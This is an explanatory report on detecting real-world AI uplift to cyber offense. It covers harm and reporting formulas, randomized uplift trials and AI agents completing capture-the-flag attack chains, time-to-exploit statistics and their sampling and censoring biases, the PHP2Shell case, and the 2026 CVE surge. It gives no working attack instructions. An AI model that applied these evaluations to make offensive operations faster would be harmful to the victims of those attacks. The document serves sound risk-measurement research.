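# Detecting Real-World AI Uplift to Cyber Offense from Observational Data

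## What is AI uplift to cyber offense, and why look for it in real-world data?

AI uplift to cyber offense is the difference between what attackers achieve with AI and what the same attackers would have achieved without it. The attackers may be criminals seeking money or intelligence services seeking secrets, and uplift may mean more attacks, faster attacks, or attacks that succeed more often. Some researchers look for uplift by running tests in which a model, or a person using one, tries to break into a practice system. Others study observational data, which are records of events that researchers did not assign or control, such as intrusions that companies disclose, complaints that victims file with the police, and prices that sellers ask on criminal forums. Measuring uplift from these records is difficult because they don't show what the attackers would have done without AI.

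Most of the records concern software flaws or the deception of people, and a few terms recur. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what an attacker wants. A known exploited vulnerability (KEV) is one listed in a catalogue because there is evidence that attackers have used it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before anyone has publicly disclosed or patched it. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up credentials or money, or into running harmful code.

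Sources define "zero-day" differently, which affects counts. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a program to secure critical software, uses the term for any flaw unknown to the software's developers, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The thousands of zero-days that Anthropic credits to its AI model Claude Mythos Preview are therefore flaws the model found and should not be counted as attacks.

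### A comparison with a world that did not happen

Uplift is easy to mistake for change over time. Suppose the police close a large criminal marketplace, and attacks fall by 10 percent that year when they would have fallen by 30 percent without AI. The uplift is positive even though attacks fell. Attacks can also rise without any uplift, for example because more businesses have moved their records online. Some factors, called confounders, affect both AI use and attacks, so the two can rise or fall together without one causing the other. For example, a well-funded new gang might adopt AI early and also launch many attacks for reasons unrelated to AI.

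People who argue about uplift also tend to conflate four separate claims: that a model can do something useful to an attacker, that attackers use it, that their attacks have changed as a result, and that victims suffer more harm. Any of the first three can be true while the next is false. A model may be able to write flawless phishing emails, but criminals may not use it. They may use it to save time but send the same number of messages as before. Or they may send twice as many, but filters may stop all the extra ones.

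The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI. But it says it is "uncertain" whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

### Harm, and the record of harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break expected annual harm from a given type of attack into four factors:

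*harm = number of actors × attacks per actor × probability of success × damage per success*

They first estimate each factor for a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI, drawing on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. Then they ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on standard cybersecurity tests. They distinguish a rise in the chance of success ("efficacy uplift"), a rise in the number of attacks ("volume uplift") and a new ability to attack larger or better-defended victims ("target uplift").

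A hypothetical example shows why the factors need separate attention. Suppose that without AI, 1,000 attackers launch 10 attacks each in a year, 2 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That comes to 200 successes and $10 million in losses. Suppose that with AI, the same year would have had 1,200 attackers launching 15 attacks each, with 2.5 percent succeeding and an average loss of $40,000 because many of the extra victims are small firms. That comes to 450 successes and $18 million in losses. The uplift is $8 million, or 80 percent, although no single factor rose by more than 50 percent. An analyst who tracked only the average loss per incident would have seen a decrease.

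In the models that Murray and colleagues built, 2025-level AI raised total risk in seven of nine scenarios, and none of the four factors alone accounted for most of the rise. These results rest on structured guesses, which came from nine human experts for one scenario and from language models playing the part of experts for the others. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities of success, and one would hope to measure those quantities by counting real attacks.

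Counting, however, adds a second line of arithmetic:

*recorded incidents = true incidents × share detected × share reported*

Here, "share reported" means the share of detected incidents that reach whichever body keeps the count. A small table, again with invented numbers, shows how reporting rates can affect a trend.

| What happens | Attempts | Success rate | True incidents | Detected | Reported | Recorded |
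|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 40% | 25% | 100 |
| Attempts double, nothing else changes | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 40% | 25% | 200 |
| Attempts double, defenses improve | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 40% | 25% | 100 |
| Attempts double, against small firms that monitor little | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 25% | 20% | 100 |
| Attempts double, monitoring improves and a new law requires reports | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 60% | 40% | 480 |
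| Attempts stay level, same monitoring and same law | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 60% | 40% | 240 |

Attempts double in four of these cases, but the change in the recorded total ranges from none to a nearly fivefold rise. In the last case, attackers' activity doesn't change, yet the recorded total more than doubles. The total depends on three unknown numbers, so a trend in it is evidence about attackers only if there is separate evidence on detection and reporting.

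### Why tests do not settle the matter

A controlled experiment avoids these problems because it includes the comparison that observational data lacks. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people access to a model, withhold it from another, and compare the results. AI developers refer to such studies in their safety rules, sometimes vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one framework for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift" without giving a figure for "material".

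The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the most relevant study of this kind for cyber offense from RAND, an American nonprofit research institution. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants had AI tools, with models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers sorted participants into skill tiers and gave them exercises in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and using vulnerabilities. The exercises were arranged into three complete attack chains.

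AI access generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as an "onboarding" effect, meaning that AI mainly gave beginners some basic skills and a reason to keep going, rather than a boost across every task. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was also not statistically significant. Safeguards led the AI to refuse requests from half of the participants who had access to it, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests.

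A non-significant result here does not mean there was no effect. With about 78 people in each group and a completion rate near one half, where the margin of error is widest, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between groups is roughly 16 percentage points. For subgroups half that size, it is about 22 points. An 18-point gain among novices is therefore compatible with either no effect or a very large one. If nobody in either group can complete a chain, completion rates can't show whether AI helped a little or not at all.

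The result was also soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands and work through a task by itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human mostly dealt with processes that had hung. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026 and the follow-up on June 25.

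The follow-up has no control group, so strictly it measures capability, not uplift. The people in the earlier trial who worked without AI do provide a rough baseline, and compared with them, the gain for a novice on the hard challenges is very large. We shouldn't assume the same gain for working criminals because, unlike a volunteer with no tools, they can buy or copy exploits that somebody else wrote. For an attacker who already has a working exploit, the uplift on that step may be close to zero. The challenges were also "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and there was no defender to notice the attack. Sperisen and colleagues make this point too, and add that AI may also be helping defenders, which a test of offense alone doesn't measure.

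This limitation remains as models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of cyber tasks by the time a human expert would need. It reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of tasks leading models complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the set on every attempt, and a later version became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated company networks. Those networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside. AISI calls such evaluations an "imperfect measure" of real-world impact and says they do not establish how well the capabilities will work against defended systems.

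### The decision to use a capability

Even a perfect test of what AI can do would not measure whether attackers will choose to use it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) base their argument in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* on this omission. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Risk analysis ordinarily covers what could go wrong, how often it will happen and how bad it will be. A capability test identifies something that could go wrong, but only partly addresses how often it will happen. The frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the technique, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect if it cuts costs, lets them run many operations in parallel, requires little expertise or gets past existing defenses. The severity depends on who adopts it and whether AI lets them carry out attacks they couldn't before.

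Their main example is phishing. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center detected no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023 over 2022, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a nonprofit, saw a gradual rise in phishing until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a program that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reason that if closing one supplier of domain names could cause that drop, writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back. They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible recipients reply. If Herley is right, how convincing an AI-written email is may be the wrong thing to test.

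The argument about adoption is sound, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Complaint totals are recorded incidents, so the second formula applies to them, and phishing could have grown while victims reported a smaller share of it. The Freenom closure also came only a few months after ChatGPT's release, and a drop that size could easily hide a modest contribution from AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow for another explanation, that attackers adopt new tools gradually. They were also writing about chatbots that help with one part of the job. Sperisen and colleagues tested agents that carry out a whole exercise, so the objection that AI speeds up a step that wasn't holding attackers back has less force against them. Finding out whether attackers use such agents, and what they gain, still requires evidence about attackers themselves.

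### What the incident record leaves open

Real-world data is useful because records of actual attacks include the attackers' choices, the defenders' responses and the losses, all of which tests leave out. However, these records lack the control group that makes a trial convincing.

Bengio and colleagues write that most of what is known about attackers' adoption of AI comes from incident reports and from threat intelligence, the research that security companies and AI developers publish about attackers. Any trend in those sources, they write, "may be due to AI assistance or other unrelated factors". For example, reported attacks could rise just because detection improved.

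They do assess AI's role in the 2024 and 2025 trends for each threat. They judge that AI very likely contributed to the increase in phishing and deepfakes, but that its contribution to the theft of data and credentials appears limited and probably secondary to other causes. They reach the phishing judgment because AI systems are clearly capable of the work and several sources report attackers using them for it. It is reasonable to infer a change in attacks from capability and adoption, but without an estimate of how much phishing there would have been anyway, this inference doesn't provide an estimate of uplift.

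*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) ran into the same problem when it tried to classify AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, among other things. It judged that both the use of AI and the total number of attacks had likely increased, but declined to give a classification because no available source reports breaches in the sector by degree of AI involvement. Even its limited analysis assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve AI in some way. If that is right, better labeling would help less than one might hope, because a count of "AI-enabled" attacks would be little different from a count of sophisticated attacks and would not show how many would have happened without AI.

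### Model releases as reference points

One way around the missing comparison is to look for a change in the data after attackers gain access to a stronger model. That requires dates, and for 2026 these are the main ones:

- April 7: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected companies and organizations, for defensive work.
- April 23: OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users, and on April 24 to developers through its programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).
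- June 9: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the rest of the sequence: the company suspended access for all users on June 12, after the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on July 1.
- September 3: OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra for a limited set of organizations, with wider access due within days. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and the company kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

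None of these dates marks a sharp change in what attackers could do. Mythos Preview went to defenders, so its first effect on the data might well be a wave of newly disclosed vulnerabilities, with no change among attackers. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic released it with filters that block many security-related requests, including quite a few harmless ones. The June suspension is a poor natural experiment because GPT-5.5 and several other models stayed available throughout. Attackers can also run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on their own machines, where no provider can cut them off. The models that solved RAND's challenges for less than $20 were already public in April, so a search for uplift that starts with the spring releases may begin too late.

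## Are attackers exploiting vulnerabilities faster?

If AI is making attackers faster, the change should show up in time to exploit, the time from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. The figure is negative if the attack came first. A patch reveals the flaw in the old code, so an attacker can work backward from it to an exploit and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, reports that Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines from public patches within hours.

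Counts that follow every vulnerability for the same length of time show little change up to mid-2026 in how quickly attackers exploit them. The best-known figures on real attacks show the time to exploitation falling from months or years in 2018 to zero or below, but most of that fall happened before AI could do this work, and much of it comes from how people compiled the figures.

### Three series that disagree

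Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, measures the time from a patch's release to the first exploitation it knows of, and reports the mean. SecurityBuzz's *Cybercriminals Shave Exploitation Times to Record Lows* lists Mandiant's means as 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020–21, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. *Understanding the new negative time-to-exploit* (Lammerts, 2025) reports a mean of -1 day for 2024, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates -7 days for 2025.

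VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, keeps its own catalogue of KEVs and measures the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation. Its report *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that this median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited on or before publication day also fell, from 28.93 to 23.43 percent.

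The most dramatic series comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Resilient Cyber credits to Sergej Epp, Sysdig's security chief. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* groups vulnerabilities by the year in their CVE number and gives a median time to exploit of 771 days for 2018, 68 for both 2021 and 2022, 5.3 for 2023, and zero for 2025 and 2026. The press has presented this drop as an effect of AI, for example in Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*.

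| | Mandiant | VulnCheck | Zero Day Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Release of the patch | Publication of the CVE | Publication of the CVE in the US government's vulnerability database |
| End date | First known exploitation, sometimes estimated | Earliest evidence of exploitation | First confirmed exploitation or, for some older entries, release of exploit code |
| Sample | 60 vulnerabilities for 2018–19, 138 for 2023, 112 for 2024 | 495 that entered the catalogue in the first half of 2026, whatever their age | About 3,500 since 2018, by year of CVE number; only 44 for 2026 |
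| Average | Mean | Median | Median, plus a mean that leaves out the top and bottom 5% |
| Zero-days | In the mean, as negative values | In the median; share also reported separately | In both averages, except delays below -180 days |
| Latest result | -7 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | 0 days (median for 2026) |

The gap between 80 days and zero comes mainly from the choice of sample. Suppose attackers first exploit a 2019 vulnerability in March 2026. VulnCheck counts it in 2026, with a delay of about seven years, while Epp counts it in 2019, so Epp's 2026 group contains only young vulnerabilities. The two samples draw on largely the same records, since VulnCheck supplies 74 percent of Epp's exploitation dates, according to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*. Even so, attackers had exploited 23 percent of the vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's sample by publication day, compared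 with 68 percent in Epp's.

Changes in how Mandiant selects its sample have lowered the mean delay between disclosure and exploitation. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) covered 60 vulnerabilities that either received a CVE number or were exploited in the 2018–19 period. These included a few with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012 that attackers first used in 2019. The samples for 2023 and 2024 contain only vulnerabilities disclosed in those years, so delays of that length can't occur in them. A single vulnerability with a delay of seven years adds about 43 days to the mean of a sample of 60, unless analysts drop it as an outlier.

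Zero-days also pull the mean down as their share grows. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a summary on Google's community forum, puts their share at 58 percent in 2018–19 and 70 percent in 2023 (97 of 138). If attackers always exploited zero-days 20 days before the patch and everything else 30 days after it, the mean would be zero when zero-days were 60 percent of the sample and -5 days when they were 70 percent, even though no attacker had become faster. The share may have grown because defenders got better at detecting zero-days, one of the explanations in Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The exploitation dates are also uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that the date of first exploitation often goes undisclosed, or is given only as a month or a quarter.

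The timing also fits poorly with an AI explanation. Lbath and colleagues point out that Mandiant's mean had already fallen by 58 days, to 5 days, by 2023, before systems based on language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software. AI can't explain that drop, though it might explain some of the further drop to -7 days.

VulnCheck's two results are consistent because a smaller share of exploitation came by publication day and a larger share came in the weeks just after it. In 2025, attackers had exploited 29 percent of the sample by publication day and half by day 120, a difference of 21 percentage points. In the first half of 2026, they had exploited 23 percent by publication day and half by day 80, a difference of 27 points over a shorter interval.

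That could mean attackers are reacting faster to new disclosures, or that more of the vulnerabilities available to them are new. CVE publication grew by 45 percent over the previous half-year, and a larger share of new vulnerabilities would make the typical exploited one younger even if attackers treated each one as before. Changes in who reports attacks may also contribute. Garrity counts 79 sources that were first to report exploitation of at least one vulnerability in the half-year, led by Patchstack with 70 and CrowdSec with 64.

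### How unfinished data produces negative numbers

The Zero Day Clock's data for recent years is right-censored, meaning that it leaves out exploitation that hasn't happened yet. Suppose attackers will eventually exploit 100 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in some year, 30 of them 10 days before disclosure, 15 in the first month after it, and 55 later than that. The median delay from disclosure to exploitation for all 100 is more than a month, because more than half are exploited after the first month.

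Now suppose an analyst counts early, when only 5 of those 55 late attacks have happened. The analyst sees 50 exploited vulnerabilities, 30 of them with a delay of -10 days, so the median is -10 days. The measured share of zero-days doubles from 30 to 60 percent, even though attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

As the example shows, a partial year of data can make the mean delay negative even when the full year's mean would be positive, because the missing vulnerabilities all have long delays. Gerlach (2026) disputes this in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, a blog post for the security vendor StackHawk, which reports that the clock's mean for 2026 had reached -23 hours by August. Gerlach concedes that a partial year biases the figure downward but argues that the bias can only pull it toward zero and "cannot manufacture a negative one". Gerlach is right that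 a negative delay for a single vulnerability requires a real attack before disclosure, but an average also depends on which other vulnerabilities are in the sample.

The same thing can happen to a mean, which is what Gerlach was writing about. Suppose the 15 attacks in the first month came an average of 5 days after disclosure, the 5 late attacks seen so far came after 40 days each, and all 55 late attacks will eventually average 300 days. The mean for all attacks is then about 163 days after disclosure, while the mean for those seen so far is half a day before it.

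Trimming the mean, as Epp does, makes the problem worse here. Gerlach also finds the trimming reassuring, because he thinks it keeps a handful of extreme zero-days from dragging the mean down. But dropping two values from each end of the 50 lowers the mean to about -1.8 days, because it removes two of the sample's few long delays.

The effect on the real series must be substantial. When Epp's yearly figures were audited on May 11, 2026, vulnerabilities from 2018 had been open to attack for about eight years. One published on the first day of 2025 was 495 days old, and one from the first day of 2026 was 130 days old. Neither could have shown a delay of 771 days, even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed. Epp lists right-censoring as a limitation and states that it biases recent values downward, but the headline chart still plots complete and incomplete years on one line.

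Censoring doesn't fully explain the drop in median time to exploitation. Attackers had at least two years and four months to exploit vulnerabilities from 2023, yet the median for that year is still 5.3 days, compared with 68 days for 2022.

### Missing records from the early years

The early years of the series have the opposite problem, because missing records can make delays look too long. Jericho argues in *Zero Day Clock* that the trend mostly reflects skewed data, because almost nobody was systematically recording exploitation in 2018. The US cybersecurity agency CISA launched its KEV catalogue only in November 2021, according to Epp, and VulnCheck dates from the same year. If attackers used a 2018 vulnerability within a week and nobody recorded it, the first recorded attack might be from 2020, and the data would show a delay of years instead of days.

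A rough calculation with Epp's medians supports Jericho. The medians are 771 days for vulnerabilities from 2018, 485 for 2019 and 231 for 2020. Counted from the middle of each year, they end in August 2020, October 2020 and February 2021, so the typical "first" attacks on all three years' vulnerabilities fall within about six months of each other. That pattern is easier to explain if record keeping increased around then than if attackers' speed improved three separate times.

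Jericho also criticizes the site for defining its measure in one place as the time to confirmed exploitation and in another as the time until an exploit was available. The site used the term "weaponized exploits" without defining it, and it measured from the publication of the CVE, which may come well after the real disclosure. Suppose a researcher describes a vulnerability on March 1, attackers use it on March 5 and the CVE appears on March 10. The delay from disclosure is 4 days, but the site would record -5 and count a zero-day. Jericho gives this kind of error as one reason the site had 320 zero-days for 2024 when VulnDB, a commercial database, had 89. Jericho works on VulnDB and so has a stake in the comparison, but a gap that wide needs some explanation.

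Epp has since tightened the method. An earlier version, still online at Zero Day Clock, counted the appearance of demonstration code on GitHub as an exploit and set negative delays to zero before taking the median. The current version includes only vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation. It still takes 19 percent of its dates from a database of exploit code, to fill gaps before 2022, so the end date means something different in part of the early data. Past values also change between versions, and the 2021 median, which Resilient Cyber quoted as 84 days, is now 68. I would not use the slope of this series as evidence about AI without a fixed method and comparable records.

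### Counting within a fixed window

A sounder approach is to follow every vulnerability for the same length of time after disclosure and count the ones that attackers exploit in that period. In the example above, attackers exploit 45 vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure, and that number is the same whether the analyst counts early or ten years later.

Garrity counts about 200 CVEs published in the first half of 2026 that reached KEV status within 31 days of publication, against 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. Garrity groups CVEs by half-year but labels the two earlier figures only by year. If they covered full years, early exploitation would have doubled, but they almost certainly cover half-years. Epp's data, drawn mostly from VulnCheck, contain about 300 vulnerabilities from 2024 that attackers exploited by publication day, so a full-year count within 31 days could hardly be as low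 as 196. The same check gives the same result for 2025.

The figure of 200 will probably rise a little, because Garrity published in July, when some June vulnerabilities had not yet been public for 31 days, and evidence of an attack often surfaces late. The count also would not change if attackers started exploiting vulnerabilities on day 2 instead of day 20. But it does not show the surge in early attacks that the Zero Day Clock seems to imply.

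Lbath and colleagues reach a similar result with CISA's catalogue. They took CVEs that CISA listed within 90 days of publication and followed each for at least 104 days. The median time from publication to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The share that CISA listed on or before publication day was 24 to 30 percent, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared later in 2026, a median of 5 days after publication, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

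This series also has weaknesses. The interval it measures ends when CISA lists a vulnerability, possibly some time after the first attack, and CISA lists only a fraction of the vulnerabilities attackers use. VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities in Garrity's sample, and only 12 of them were in CISA's catalogue. The median is also already only 2 to 5 days, so a change from days to hours would be hard to detect.

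Still, two catalogues with different rules both show stable early exploitation. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept up with a larger number of more serious vulnerabilities, or that attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways the catalogues capture. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. They also cover only vulnerabilities published by mid-July 2026, so they can't show any effect of the models released that autumn.

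### Speed after the break-in

Some criminal groups specialize in breaking into networks and then pass the access to another group, which may steal data or deploy ransomware. Kutscher reports that in Mandiant's data, the median time between entry and this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The 22-second hand-off time is a poor measure of how fast attackers work, because prior arrangement between the groups can explain it without automation. The group that breaks in now often installs its partner's malware during the initial infection, so it doesn't have to find a buyer or negotiate a sale. Hand-offs also became more common, rising from 4 percent of investigations in 2022 to 9 percent in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In one 2025 case the article describes, about 70 minutes passed between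 the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity.

By contrast, median dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before being detected, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Long espionage operations and North Korean workers who obtained jobs under false identities drove much of the increase, with a median of 122 days in both categories. A longer dwell time can mean stealthier attackers, slower defenders or a different mix of cases, so it is no better than the hand-off time as a measure of AI uplift. Kutscher judges that 2025 was not the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

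### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP2Shell case shows how much the choice of dates matters. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. News of the flaws had leaked before the release, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before servers were patched. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the mass patching that the news set off worldwide. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

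Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came quickly. By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). Experts told Greig that most of the available exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

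The date of the "first attack" depends on who was watching and on whether a failed attempt counts. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) each draw on the publisher's own sensor network. Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) describes a successful attack on a researcher's decoy server.

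| Date in October (UTC) | Event | Time from patch |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Earliest attempts that Amazon found, per Greig | -4 days |
| 20, 21:57 | First exploit-like request at OffSeq | -16 hours |
| 21, 08:36 | Earliest related activity at GreyNoise | -5 hours |
| 21, 10:37 | First request blocked at CrowdSec | -3 hours |
| 26 | Red Code reports success on a decoy; CISA lists both flaws | +5 days |
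| 28, 05:14 | First success on a GreyNoise sensor | +7 days |

The time to exploit for this pair of flaws therefore ranges from -4 to +7 days, depending on which date an analyst chooses. A count of flaws exploited within 31 days would include both regardless.

Real intrusions followed. On October 28, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) put the number of servers at 25 and attributed the attack to a suspected China-linked group using an AI-assisted exploit chain. But the feared mass exploitation had not appeared by late October. CrowdSec saw attack requests from 1,187 addresses in five days, and toward the end the number of new addresses held at about 130 a day.

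Even the attempts before the patch are poor evidence that AI sped attackers up. The leak gave them a head start, and several people had found the PHP flaw independently. Lbath and colleagues note that three parties reported it within six weeks. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the maintainers had known about it for two years. An attacker could therefore have found it long before October.

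## Does the surge in disclosed vulnerabilities mean more attacks?

The two PHP flaws were among roughly 17,000 vulnerabilities added to the CVE catalogue in October 2026, about four times as many as in January. That surge does not by itself mean more attacks, because a CVE records only that people found and published a flaw, and most people who do either are defenders. The number of vulnerabilities with evidence of use in attacks also rose in 2026, though the size of the increase varies by source. None of these counts shows whether the attackers had help from AI.

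### How a flaw becomes a CVE

First, someone finds the flaw, with or without AI. The finder may work for the software's maker, for a security company or independently. A CVE numbering authority, an organization that the CVE program allows to issue entries, then gives the flaw a number. The authority is typically the maker of the affected product or a security research company. It publishes the record, often weeks or months later so that the maker can fix the flaw first. Someone also scores the flaw's severity from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical".

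Each step can change the count even if attackers' behavior stays the same. If more people look for flaws, they will find more. Numbering authorities also differ in what they treat as a vulnerability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives Linux as an example in its data set *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). The Linux project became a numbering authority in February 2024 and then issued CVEs for thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025. Cisco lowered its own count in August 2026 by releasing several flaws under a single CVE number. Greenbone, a maker of vulnerability scanners, pointed out that the CVE program discourages this.

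Disclosures cluster because vendors publish on schedules. Microsoft releases most of its fixes once a month, and its July 2026 update covered 622 vulnerabilities. The previous record was 206, set in June, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) lists another 427 in Chromium, the code underlying Microsoft's Edge browser, which bring the July total to 1,049 if they are counted.

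Severity scores can completely hide a surge in disclosures. The US government's National Vulnerability Database adds its own severity ratings to CVEs, but submissions grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Poleg (2026), in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, notes that the database rates roughly the same number of records each month, however many come in. If it rates 3,000 a month and half of them are severe, it will show 1,500 severe vulnerabilities whether there were 4,000 new CVEs that month or 16,000. Poleg therefore uses the numbering authority's score, and Epoch AI does too where one exists.

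### The size of the surge

Epoch AI follows 21 large organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux project, to exclude submissions from less reputable sources. Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, these organizations had never published more than about 490 high- and critical-severity CVEs in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July.

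Even the baseline can change, because organizations revise old records. Epoch AI first put the June figure at more than 3.5 times the previous high, then lowered that to more than 3 times after revisions raised the previous high from about 440 to about 490.

Epoch AI's later data run to the end of November. They cover all numbering authorities, so they don't extend the series for the 21 organizations, but they show how the total changed.

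| 2026 | All CVEs | High or critical | Share of scored CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,275 | 2,035 | 50% |
| February | 4,417 | 1,905 | 45% |
| March | 5,923 | 2,926 | 51% |
| April | 5,649 | 2,561 | 47% |
| May | 6,824 | 3,247 | 53% |
| June | 7,815 | 4,125 | 55% |
| July | 9,756 | 5,421 | 58% |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 | 61% |
| September | 14,922 | 7,748 | 57% |
| October | 17,001 | 8,492 | 53% |
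| November | 17,223 | 7,995 | 51% |

The total grew by 14 to 26 percent each month from June to October, then by 1 percent in November. The number of severe flaws fell slightly in November, though about 1,500 of that month's records had no severity score yet. The share of flaws rated severe peaked in August. One flat month is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, but it is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from the summer's growth.

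The April announcement is also a poor starting point for the surge. Poleg observes that the major vendors' counts were already climbing in February and March, and across all authorities March had more severe CVEs than April. Epoch AI attributes the early rise to people using Mythos Preview to find bugs before Anthropic announced it. That may account for part of the March figure, but delays between finding and publishing a flaw make any start date imprecise.

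The growth rate also depends on the counting rules. Greig reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, roughly double, while Epoch AI's count nearly tripled over the same months.

### Better models or bigger budgets?

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that flaws became easier to find, but adds that people also became more interested in finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also considers spending. Anthropic offered the organizations in Project Glasswing up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. High and critical CVEs from the 21 organizations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. A much better model could explain this increase, but so could a sudden rise in spending on models that were already good enough.

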